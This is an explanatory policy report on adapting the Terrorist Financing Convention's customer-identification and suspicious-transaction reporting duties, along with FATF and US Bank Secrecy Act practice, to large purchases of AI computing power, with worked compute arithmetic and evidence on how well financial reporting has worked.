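# Customer identification and suspicious-transaction reporting under the Terrorist Financing Convention as a model for large purchases of AI computing power

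## The treaty, the reporting duty and the purchase of AI compute

The International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism, or Terrorist Financing Convention, is a 1999 United Nations treaty. Its parties agree to criminalize the funding of terrorism, to help one another prosecute it, and to require banks and other financial firms to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the United States adapt the banking rules to the supply of computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). Customers who wanted enough computing power to train one of the most powerful models would have to prove their identity, and in some cases the supplier would have to notify the government.

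### The Terrorist Financing Convention

France started the negotiations in the autumn of 1998 with the backing of the Group of Eight, a forum of large industrial powers. The drafting committee needed only two sessions, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 9 December 1999, according to the State Department's account in the U.S. Senate's *International Convention for Suppression of Financing Terrorism* (2000). The treaty entered into force on 10 April 2002, thirty days after the twenty-second ratification. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page on the Convention lists 191 parties, nearly every state in the world. This is strong evidence that states accept the text, but weaker evidence that they agree on whom it covers. When Iran joined in October 2025, it reserved the designation of terrorist groups to its Supreme National Security Council, according to the United Nations'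 (2025) notice to the other parties.

Under Article 2 of the Convention (1999), in the Centre for International Law's text, a person commits an offence if that person "unlawfully and wilfully, provides or collects funds" intending or knowing that they will go towards a terrorist act. Such an act is either an offence under one of nine older treaties, such as those on hijacking, hostage-taking and bombing, or any other act meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government. The financing offence is complete once someone provides or collects funds with that intention or knowledge, even if the money is never spent.

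Terrorist financing is hard to detect because a transfer to a would-be bomber looks like any other transfer, and what makes it criminal is what the sender intends or knows. Police who start tracing the money after an attack are too late to prevent it, so Article 18 of the convention requires states to make financial institutions identify their customers, watch for unusual transactions and report those they suspect of stemming from crime. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) notes in a 2003 handbook for people drafting the national laws that this general duty is binding, but that states need only consider adopting most of the detailed measures under it. Those measures come from the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, and the recommendations are not legally binding either.

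The duty falls on banks because they see transactions before any official does and already hold, for their own business, much of what an investigator would want to know. Having banks check transactions and report only the suspicious ones costs the state less than reading everyone's bank records itself, and it exposes fewer people's records to the state.

Governments also use this method outside finance. Airlines must verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and telecommunications companies in some countries must retain data on what their customers do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how companies that rent out computing power could help to regulate AI, gives both examples and argues that these companies could be a "first line of detection" for breaches of AI rules. Whether they could depends partly on what they sell and how much they can see of how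 customers use it.

### How a developer gets compute

Compute is computing power used to train or run AI models. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or do work. For the most advanced models, both happen in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, which developers can obtain in several ways.

Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sell AI chips, and Google and Amazon have their own. The sale is often indirect. *AI Chip Owners*, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of who holds the world's AI chips, notes that a chip maker's immediate customer can be a company that assembles servers, which then go to the eventual user. A chip maker that identified its customer might therefore learn only the assembler's name.

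More often, a developer rents computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. US rules call this service infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and a company that offers it is generally called a compute provider. Many cloud customers rent some machines for an afternoon with a credit card, but the largest customers do not. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly through long-term contracts, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes.

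Some computing capacity is also resold. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, and Epoch AI reports that Microsoft rents this capacity to its own customers. SpaceX, which has an in-house AI developer, now rents part of its data centres to Anthropic and Google. When capacity is resold, the company that runs the chips may know its direct customer well but know nothing about that customer's customers.

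Some developers do not buy computing power because they belong to the company that owns the chips. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, for example, work mostly on their parent companies' hardware. A duty triggered by a sale would not cover this internal use unless the rule counted it as a purchase.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's methodology, Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Rules for a handful of large firms would therefore cover most of the chips, but a customer who wanted to avoid questions would go to the owners of the other 29%.

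### FLOP, TPP and chip-hours

A bank measures every transaction in money. Compute has several units, and they measure different things.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, written as a power of ten because it is so large. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be among the most capable, and its developer takes on extra duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, explains why regulators use this measure. More training compute has tended to mean a more capable model, a developer can estimate the total before training begins, and outsiders such as compute providers can potentially check it without seeing anything proprietary. According to the study, however, the link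 between compute and capability has weakened as developers find other ways to improve their models.

FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second, while FLOP counts the total number of operations. US export controls use a measure of speed called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits (binary digits) in each number it handles. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. Many chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so their TPP is roughly the same whichever speed the maker quotes.

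Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. Egan and Heim base much of their case on this billing practice, because a provider that knows a customer's chip-hours can work out how many operations the customer ran without looking at the customer's code or data.

The conversion goes like this:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

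Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run actually achieves; chips spend a good deal of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Take round figures: 32,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second (the chip with a TPP of 16,000 above), running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Then

32,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 10^26 FLOP

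The bill for this run would show about 69 million chip-hours, or nearly $140 million at an assumed two dollars per chip-hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the European figure, would need a tenth of the chip-hours, or 3,200 chips for the same 90 days. The European Commission (2025) also lists a hardware-based approach in the training-compute annex to its guidelines for developers.

The provider knows for certain how many chips the customer used and for how many hours, and can look up their peak speed. It may have to guess the fourth quantity in the calculation, utilisation, but assuming 100% gives an upper limit on the computation the customer could have done on those chips, here about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A company that sells chips outright knows how many it shipped and how fast they are, but not how long the buyer will run them or on what. A duty on sellers would therefore have to be based on capacity,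 measured in TPP or something similar, while a duty on cloud companies could be based on the number of operations.

One long contract to purchase compute can also cover many training runs, along with work that isn't training at all. Epoch AI measures the big developers' holdings in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. At the end of 2025 it put OpenAI at about 1.7 million of them. If an H100 roughly matches the round speed used above, a fleet of that size could complete the 10^26 run in about forty hours, though in practice OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. Unlike a bank's report of a transfer, which covers the act the law targets, a cloud company's report of a contract covers only the means to train models, perhaps many times over.

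### The proposal and what it might be for

In its simplest form, the proposal would require a firm that sells or rents out a large amount of compute to identify the customer, a practice known in banking as know-your-customer (KYC). The firm would also have to tell a government office about any purchase that is large enough to train a powerful model or that looks suspicious for some other reason.

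People often use the label KYC for both customer identification and transaction reporting, but a legislature could adopt either alone. If it required only identification, providers would keep verified customer records that the government would see only on request, which would help an investigator after something had gone wrong. Reporting alone would tell the government promptly about a very large purchase, but the buyer might turn out to be a shell company. The financial rules require both identification and reporting, and they have two kinds of report. A suspicious-transaction report depends on someone's judgment, while a threshold report is due whenever a transaction exceeds a fixed size, however innocent it looks.

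Two differences from banking come up repeatedly in discussions of the idea. The threshold, the number of operations that identifies a powerful model, changes as training methods improve. Cloud customers also expect the provider not to look at their code and data, which may be their most valuable trade secrets. Another concern is that a developer might split a large project among several accounts or providers to keep each piece small, as bank customers do with cash in what the law calls structuring.

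The drafter of a reporting duty for compute must first decide what the reports are for. The Convention's preventive duties serve one purpose, which Article 2 sets, and a bank clerk who is suspicious at least suspects a crime. The Convention has no counterpart for compute, and someone who orders 32,000 chips for three months is most likely running an ordinary business. Egan and Heim hope to serve several aims at once, but these aims call for different designs.

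One aim is export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but when Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them through the cloud with no formal oversight. A duty with this aim is mainly about who the customer is, who owns it, and whether it is fronting for somebody else. It could exempt domestic customers entirely.

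A group could also misuse compute by training a model to help it make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. This is the risk most like terrorist financing, but also the one that a duty based on purchase size addresses least well. Egan and Heim concede that some smaller, specialised models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons, and these models take far too little compute to reach any threshold industry could accept. A rule on large purchases would catch a malicious customer only if the plan needed a frontier model.

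The remaining aim is public oversight. A government should know who is training the most powerful models and at what scale, so that it can check developers' promises and get some warning of a sudden advance. Identification adds little here, because everyone knows who the main developers are, but outsiders don't know how much compute they use. Epoch AI, for example, could say only that Google DeepMind probably had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A report could replace that estimate with an actual figure, but not under a rule written for foreign customers. A rule that applied only to sales wouldn't produce the figure either, because DeepMind runs mostly on chips that Google already owns.

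## How a bank identifies a customer and files a report

A bank clerk who asks a new customer for a passport is following national law. In most countries, the details of that law come from FATF's recommendations, and only its outline comes from the Terrorist Financing Convention, which covers customer identification and suspicious-transaction reporting by banks in one subparagraph, Article 18(1)(b).

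### What Article 18 requires

The Terrorist Financing Convention, in the Centre for International Law's text, requires states to place duties on "financial institutions and other professions involved in financial transactions". These businesses must use "the most efficient measures available" to identify their usual and occasional customers, and anyone for whose benefit a customer opens an account. They must also report transactions "suspected of stemming from a criminal activity".

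The clause specifies no office to receive the reports, no deadline, and no penalty for a bank that fails to report. It also sets no minimum amount, so it covers suspicious transfers of any size.

The Convention then lists four measures that states "shall consider." The first is to ban accounts with unidentifiable holders or beneficiaries and make banks verify the real owners behind a transaction. The second is to have banks obtain a corporate customer's proof of incorporation and details such as its address, its directors and who has power to bind it, either from a public register, from the customer, or from both. The third is to make banks promptly report "all complex, unusual large transactions" and unusual patterns with no apparent economic or obviously lawful purpose, with legal protection for banks that report in good faith. The fourth is to make banks keep transaction records for at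 least five years.

The treaty requires a state to consider five-year record-keeping but not to adopt it, and another government would struggle to prove that a state had never considered it. Leaving the detail to FATF makes it easier to update, because FATF can revise a recommendation at a meeting, whereas the Convention's only amendment procedure covers the annexed list of older treaties. A treaty on compute would have even more reason to keep technical details out of the binding text, because they change much faster.

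The Convention binds only states, so a bank that ignores an obviously suspicious transfer breaks its own country's law, if there is one, but not the treaty. If a state never passes such a law, another party can seek negotiations and then arbitration. If the two cannot agree within six months on how to organise the arbitration, either can go to the International Court of Justice, unless one of them opted out of this procedure when it joined. Unlike much of the treaty, the preventive duty applies, "as appropriate", even when an offence has no foreign element.

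Article 18(1)(b) applies only to financial businesses, so a duty on chip sellers or other compute providers would need its own legal basis. Computing hardware may also fall outside the Convention's definition of funds. Article 1 defines funds as "assets of every kind, whether tangible or intangible", which on its face includes a rack of servers. But in its 2024 judgment in Ukraine v. Russia, the International Court of Justice held that the word covers resources provided for their monetary or financial value, and not the means of committing an attack, such as weapons.

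### Money of lawful origin

The reporting clause suits its purpose badly because it covers transactions that a bank suspects of stemming from crime, whereas terrorist financing is a crime because of what the money will be used for. Suppose a nurse sends $300 of her wages each month to a group that she knows will spend it on a bombing. She commits the offence in Article 2, since the Convention's definition covers funds "however acquired". But her wages do not stem from crime, so a bank that followed the clause literally would have nothing to report.

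A lawyer could argue that the clause still covers payments made with honestly earned money. The clause refers to transactions rather than money, and collecting funds for an attack is itself an offence, so a payment out of the group's collection account arguably stems from crime even if every donor earned the money honestly. Article 18 also opens with a duty to take "all practicable measures" to prevent the financing of terrorism, and a reading that exempts most honest earners would defeat that duty. These arguments might persuade a court, but they would not help a clerk much, and they fit the nurse's own payment poorly because that payment is itself the crime rather than the result of one.

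The drafters probably chose a test based on the money's origin because they borrowed from FATF's recommendations on money laundering, as the IMF notes in *The Sources of International Norms and Standards*. That test suits money laundering, which by definition involves the proceeds of crime. Reports on unusual large transactions could catch lawful money too, but the Convention lists that measure only for consideration, and $300 is not a large transaction.

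FATF closed the gap on 30 October 2001, seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, when it issued eight special recommendations on terrorist financing. One called on banks to report funds they suspect are linked to terrorism or meant for it, whatever the source of the funds.

A rule on compute that copied the Convention's wording would also copy its flaw. A reporting clause for compute has to cover suspected use, because the danger comes from what the customer does with the chips, even if the money that pays for them was lawfully obtained.

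### The detail in FATF's recommendations

FATF's current recommendations date from 2012, have been amended many times since, and cover both money laundering and terrorist financing. Recommendation 10 sets out customer due diligence, a wider duty that includes KYC. The duty applies when a bank takes on a customer, when an occasional customer makes a transaction above 15,000 dollars or euros, when the bank suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, and when it doubts the identity data it already holds.

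The bank must then identify the customer and verify the identity with reliable, independent documents or data. It must also find out what the customer wants the account for and which natural person ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer (the beneficial owner). It must keep checking whether the customer's transactions fit what it knows. If it cannot complete the identity checks, it must turn the customer away or end the relationship, and consider filing a report. A state that rejects a ban on unidentifiable account holders does not breach the Convention, but it falls short of FATF's standard.

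Under Recommendation 11, banks keep transaction records for at least five years, and identity records for at least five years after the relationship ends. Recommendation 20 requires a bank to file a suspicious-transaction report promptly if it suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds are the proceeds of crime or relate to terrorist financing. The report goes to the financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives and analyses such reports. FATF's notes extend the duty to report to attempted transactions and to transactions of any amount.

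Recommendation 21 protects people who report in good faith and forbids them from telling the customer or anyone else about the report ("tipping-off"). Article 18 contains no such ban, although a customer who learns of a report can move the money.

FATF addresses governments, as the Convention does, and relies on pressure from other states to get its standards into national law. A bank has no duty to follow those standards until a legislature or regulator creates one.

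### Opening an account in the United States

In the United States, the duty comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, a framework that began with a 1970 statute and was expanded by Congress in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau and the country's financial intelligence unit, writes the main regulations. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) says the 2001 act required financial institutions to maintain compliance programmes that meet minimum standards. Identifying customers is one part of a bank's programme.

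*Programs*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth before opening an account. A US company gives a place of business as its address and its taxpayer number as its identification number. If a foreign business has no identification number, the bank must instead ask for a government document certifying that the business exists.

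The bank can verify the customer's identity "within a reasonable time" after the account opens. It may look at documents, such as a driver's licence for a person or articles of incorporation for a company. It may also check a public database, ask a consumer reporting agency or contact other banks for references. It has to reach a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", and it may adjust its effort to the risk.

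When the bank cannot form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity, its written procedures should set out when to refuse or close the account, how far the customer may use the account in the meantime, and when to file a report. The bank must also have procedures for checking customers against any government list of terrorists that the Treasury designates for this purpose. It keeps the identity data for five years after the account closes.

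A bank may rely on another financial institution's checks instead of repeating them. The reliance must be reasonable, and the other institution must be federally supervised and certify every year that it has a compliance programme. A cloud company that sells through resellers might want a similar option, but resellers have no equivalent supervisor, so their certificates would provide little assurance.

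The regulation also requires the bank to understand "the nature and purpose of customer relationships" and to use that understanding to build a risk profile. The bank needs this information to judge later whether a payment is suspicious. For example, a large transfer from a phone dealer looks odd only if the bank knows that its customer imports tiles.

### Finding the owner behind a company

Until May 2018, a US bank could open an account for a company without knowing who owned it. Under a 2016 FinCEN rule, the bank must now identify every individual who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or indirectly, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) lists the data required for each: name, address, date of birth, and Social Security number or, for a foreigner, another permitted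 number.

The rule never requires more than five names, because at most four people can each own 25% of a business and the fifth name is that of the person who runs it. If five partners own 20% each, the rule requires only the name of the person who runs the business. The bank must verify that the people named are who they claim to be, but it can generally rely on the customer's certification that they are the real owners, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the certification.

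The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in January 2021, seemed likely to give banks a record to check the certification against, because it required companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN. FinCEN exempted US companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026. According to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), FinCEN will also delete the information that US persons have already filed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the change as relief for millions of law-abiding business owners "without compromising our national security". *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) noted that banks had hoped to use the database for their own checks.

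According to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States must still report their owners, but only those who are not US persons. Because the exemption depends on where a company was formed, a foreign buyer who forms a company in Delaware has nothing to report to FinCEN, even if the buyer owns all of it. The company's bank must still ask who the owner is, but it has no federal record to check the answer against. A cloud company trying to find out whether a customer is fronting for a restricted Chinese firm would also lack such a record.

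FinCEN has also reduced how often banks must check who owns a company. The 2016 rule required an ownership check every time a company opened an account, even if it opened several on the same day. Since 13 February 2026, a bank has had to check only when a company opens its first account, when the bank learns of facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, and when its own risk procedures require it. Large cloud customers also have many accounts, so a rule for compute would work better if it required checks by customer rather than by account from the start.

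On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed making this relief a permanent part of the rule. Another law firm, WilmerHale, welcomes that change in its alert *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), saying that repeated collection has little value and annoys customers. The rest of the proposal, which the firm calls more politically controversial, would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and work authorization where other risk factors justify it, and would stop them from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. WilmerHale advises banks to proceed carefully, since Congress, state authorities or a later administration might scrutinise their reasons for asking. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

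### When a bank owes a report

US banks owe both suspicious-transaction reports and threshold reports, and the main threshold report covers only cash.

The suspicious activity report, the American name for a suspicious-transaction report, has an amount test and a suspicion test. Under the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the transaction must involve or add up to at least $5,000. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect at least one of the following:

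- The money comes from illegal activity, or the customer is trying to disguise money that does.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's rules.
- The transaction has no apparent business or lawful purpose, or is not the sort this customer would normally make, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The words "reason to suspect" make the test partly objective. A bank must report a transaction if the facts in its files should have made its staff suspicious, even if nobody there was. It does not have to prove a crime, or even identify the crime it suspects.

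The ground for reporting unexplained transactions concerns what the customer is doing rather than where the money came from, so it can cover lawful money that the Convention's clause misses. It is also the easiest ground to adapt to compute. A provider could compare an order with the customer's stated business in much the same way, but only if it had first asked about that business.

FATF says banks should report suspicious transactions of any size, but because of the amount test, the rule does not require a bank to report a single small transfer to a terrorist group, however suspicious it looks. The nurse's payments of $300 a month would take seventeen months to pass $5,000. According to the eCFR, a bank may report smaller sums voluntarily, and money services businesses, such as firms that transmit money or cash cheques, have a lower threshold of $2,000.

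A bank must file a report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify one. If it has no suspect, it may take another 30 days to identify one, but must then file even if it hasn't. For violations that need immediate attention, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, it must also telephone a law enforcement agency at once. It keeps a copy of the report and the supporting documents for five years.

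The cash report is officially called the currency transaction report. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that a bank must file one when the cash a person pays in, or the cash they take out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must add together transactions by or on behalf of the same person, and has 15 days to file. A restaurant that deposits $12,000 in cash after a busy weekend will appear in one of these reports, which does not imply wrongdoing.

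FinCEN and the federal bank supervisors confirmed in October 2025 that a cash deposit of $9,900 does not require a suspicious activity report merely because it is close to the $10,000 threshold for cash reports. The bank must have some reason to think that the customer chose the amount to avoid a cash report, and choosing it for that purpose is illegal.

The cash report is the closest American precedent for a report on every very large purchase of compute, but it covers only cash, which leaves little trace. A bank doesn't have to report a $50 million wire transfer to the government unless something looks wrong. Compute contracts are more like wire transfers, since they come with invoices and named parties. Canada and Australia do require reports on international electronic transfers, so there is precedent abroad for reporting recorded transactions based on size or type alone, but a US drafter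 could not simply say that American banks already do it.

The $10,000 figure dates from the early 1970s, and US consumer prices have risen roughly eightfold since then. When the Senate Banking Committee (2025) presented a bill to update the reporting thresholds, it pointed out that they had never changed. A separate House bill, *H. R. 1799* (U.S. Congress, 2026), came out of committee in March 2026. In June the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, that it was "deeply disappointed" that her proposed reforms left the thresholds unchanged. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reported similar complaints at a meeting with her in July. By September the Treasury was considering higher thresholds and some allowance for how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks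 That Know Their Customers* (2026).

FinCEN can change a threshold faster by special order. One such order requires money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico near the border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. According to Morrison Foerster, the September 2026 version applies to specific zip codes, where the previous one covered whole counties, and expires on 1 March 2027. An order like this, with a narrow scope and an end date, may be a better precedent for a compute threshold than one that has not changed for half a century.

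### How supervisors judge the bank

Supervisors cannot check every decision a bank makes about its customers, so they focus on the bank's compliance programme. Existing rules require internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer, staff training and procedures for continuing due diligence. FinCEN's *Proposed Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution AML/CFT Programs* (2026), published in April, would keep these elements but make due diligence part of the internal controls. It would make a larger change to how supervisors respond to failures.

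The proposal separates designing a programme from running it. If a bank has designed a programme that meets the rule, FinCEN would generally take no enforcement action unless the bank had a "significant or systemic failure" in running it. Bank supervisors would normally have to give FinCEN's director 30 days' notice before taking significant action of their own. Auditors could no longer replace the bank's judgment about where its risks lie with their own. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the April proposal, proposed matching rules in July.

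FinCEN reasons that banks should spend more effort on high-risk customers and less on low-risk ones. That seems sensible, since a bank that expects a penalty for every missing form will concentrate on forms. But a lenient standard for running the programme lets a weak programme continue longer before anyone has grounds to act. Deliberate violations still bring large penalties. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty ever against a broker-dealer.

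### From an account to a report

Marlow Tile, an invented company, opens an account at a US bank. Two sisters own 50% and 30% of it, their uncle owns the remaining 20%, and a hired manager runs it. The bank obtains the company's address, taxpayer number and articles of incorporation, and verifies the identities of the sisters and the manager. The uncle's share is too small for the ownership form. The manager says that Marlow buys tiles from Spain and sells them to local builders, and that about $60,000 a month should pass through the account. The bank records this and rates the customer as low risk.

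For four months the payments fit that description. Then, over three weeks, fourteen people with no connection to construction send Marlow a total of $41,000, in payments of $1,500 to $4,500. Within days Marlow wires $38,000 to a mobile-phone wholesaler in a country where it has no suppliers. The bank does not have to file a cash report, because nobody has deposited or withdrawn cash. Each incoming payment is below the $5,000 threshold, but their total exceeds it, as does the outgoing wire.

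The bank's monitoring software compares the activity with the customer's profile and produces an alert. The alert prompts a review, and under long-standing official guidance the 30 days start only when that review gives the bank reason to suspect something. An analyst opens the file, searches for the senders and the wholesaler, and telephones the manager to ask what the payments were for. According to Morrison Foerster, regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks may ask customers about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, as long as they do not reveal that a report exists.

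Perhaps the manager explains that Marlow has started selling refurbished phones and that the fourteen people are customers who paid in advance, and the invoices and shipping papers match this explanation. The analyst then updates the profile and closes the alert. FinCEN made clear in 2025 that the bank does not have to document its decision not to file a report. If the bank chooses to document it, a short note is usually enough.

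Suppose instead that the manager says the payments are loans from friends, but can't name the friends or produce a loan agreement. The payments don't fit the customer and the bank has no reasonable explanation for them, so it files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. In the report, the bank names Marlow and the manager, describes the payments and explains why they look wrong. It doesn't have to allege terrorist financing, and has no basis for doing so, because the same pattern could come from money laundering, tax evasion, an undeclared phone business or a collection for an armed group.

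The report does not freeze the account or oblige the bank to close it, and the $38,000 has already left the country. A regulator would have more time to act with compute than with money, because a 90-day training run is still going on day 30. A report filed on a bank's timetable could arrive before the run finished, and someone could then stop it if the law gave them the power.

If the odd payments continue, the bank can file again. Under the timetable FinCEN suggests, a bank that files its first report on day 30 watches the account for another 90 days and files the next report by day 150. FinCEN says banks do not have to carry out a separate review of every customer they report, though banks had come to treat this as an obligation. It says ordinary monitoring is enough if the bank has designed it properly.

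FinCEN stores the report in a database that investigators can search. If an investigator is already looking into the phone wholesaler, a search may turn up Marlow. The investigator can then look into the fourteen senders and ask for the bank's supporting documents, which the bank must hand over. If nobody is looking into the wholesaler, the report may sit unread among millions of others. In both cases the bank has done what the law requires, and it will probably never hear what happened to its report.

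## What financial reporting has caught, missed and cost

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Three years earlier they had filed 4.3 million and 20.6 million. The report on Marlow Tile would have been one of about 13,000 suspicious activity reports filed that day. Before a government asks for similar reports on compute, it should know what the financial reports have achieved, but the evidence is surprisingly thin for a system that goes back to 1970.

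### How many reports investigators open

The best figures on what happens to reports concern cash. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement agencies had opened 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports from fiscal years 2014 to 2023 in FinCEN's search portal. By the end of that period, they had opened only 7.6% of the reports from 2014, which had been available the longest.

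Whether a report was opened is only a rough measure of whether it was used. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any of them. The portal also shows part of each report on the search screen and does not log investigators who read only that part.

The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for American banks, asked 19 banks how often law enforcement had contacted them about a suspicious-transaction report, for instance with a subpoena. The median for 2017 was 4% of reports, which excludes any that investigators used without contacting the bank. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that European authorities investigated about 10% of reports further, based on figures from national financial intelligence units.

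European totals are hard to compare with American ones. The Dutch unit received almost 3.5 million reports in 2024, up from 2.3 million a year earlier, according to AML Intelligence's *Number of STRs in Netherlands surges in 2024* (2025). But Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions, a wider category than suspicious ones, and the unit then decides which are suspicious.

Investigators can also open a case first and then look for earlier reports. At least one report named the main subject in 88.6% of the investigations that US tax investigators opened in fiscal 2025, but only 11.7% of investigations began with a report, according to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026). Most of those began with a suspicious activity report, while cash reports started only about one investigation in a hundred. The share that began with a report fell for the fourth year in a row, according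 to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, though Cato wrongly attributes the whole 11.7% to suspicious activity reports.

The 88.6% figure is less impressive than it seems, because tax investigators often look into people who run cash businesses. With more than 20 million cash reports a year, many of them will appear in one whether or not they did anything wrong.

FinCEN puts the share at 47.6% of active investigations in the FBI's organised-crime and drug programme, but only 15.1% in international terrorism, the crime the Convention targets.

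### The hijackers' bank accounts

The low figure for terrorism is consistent with the findings of the 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its staff examined the 19 hijackers' financial records to see whether any bank should have noticed something. The plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000, of which roughly $300,000 passed through US accounts over nearly two years. The hijackers opened those accounts in their own names, received about $130,000 by wire from abroad, made some large deposits and then withdrew the money in small amounts, much as foreign students do. No bank filed a suspicious activity report, and *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States*, a chapter of the staff's 2004 monograph, concludes that even with hindsight none should have.

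In September 2000 Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, who sent most of the wires for the 9/11 plot, made the largest transfer without trouble. It was for $70,000, sent from Dubai. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who led the plot, was displeased when he found out, because he thought a transfer of that size would alert the security services. Ali worked for a computer wholesaler and knew that Dubai computer firms often moved such sums, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*.

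The staff thought suspicion reports worked reasonably well against money laundering, because a launderer has to move sums that a bank can see are too large for the account. A terrorist's transactions usually look normal for the account. After the attacks, a consortium of the largest New York banks spent two years with government investigators trying to build a financial profile of a terrorist, and concluded that it could not be done. The FBI did draw up a profile of the hijackers, who had arrived at banks in groups, called themselves students and spent heavily on flight schools, but it would only help catch plotters who behaved the same way.

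The bank records could have been much more useful to an investigator who already had a suspect's name. By August 2001 the government had reason to believe that two of the hijackers, Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar, were al Qaeda operatives in the United States. Both had accounts in their real names at small New Jersey banks, and on 27 August al Hazmi used his debit card to buy tickets for the flight they later hijacked. Shared addresses and purchases could have led from these two men to three others, but to find their accounts an agent would have had to ask thousands of banks one at a time.

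The USA PATRIOT Act lets the government send a name to financial institutions nationwide at once, and they must report any match within two weeks. In fiscal 2025, agencies made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, according to FinCEN. Only 58 of the requests concerned terrorism.

This history supports requiring cloud companies to identify their customers more than it supports requiring them to report suspicious ones. If the companies kept verified customer records, a government that already suspected somebody could quickly find out which companies were renting chips to that person. But a cloud company's sales staff are no better placed than bank tellers to guess which ordinary-looking customers are dangerous.

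### Asking for an anonymous company

A search by name works only if the name on the account leads to a real person. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily a customer can set up a company without proving who they are. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 email inquiries to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Each email asked what a company would cost and what identity documents the firm would need. A firm counted as fully compliant only if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all.

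Many firms never replied. If their silence is counted as compliance, 8.4% of the inquiries in the international sample ended in an offer of an anonymous company, so a customer needed about twelve emails to get one offer. This is generous to the firms, because most of the silent ones also ignored a harmless question the researchers sent later. However, the experiment may also overstate noncompliance, because it recorded what firms wrote in emails, and some might have asked for a passport before completing the sale.

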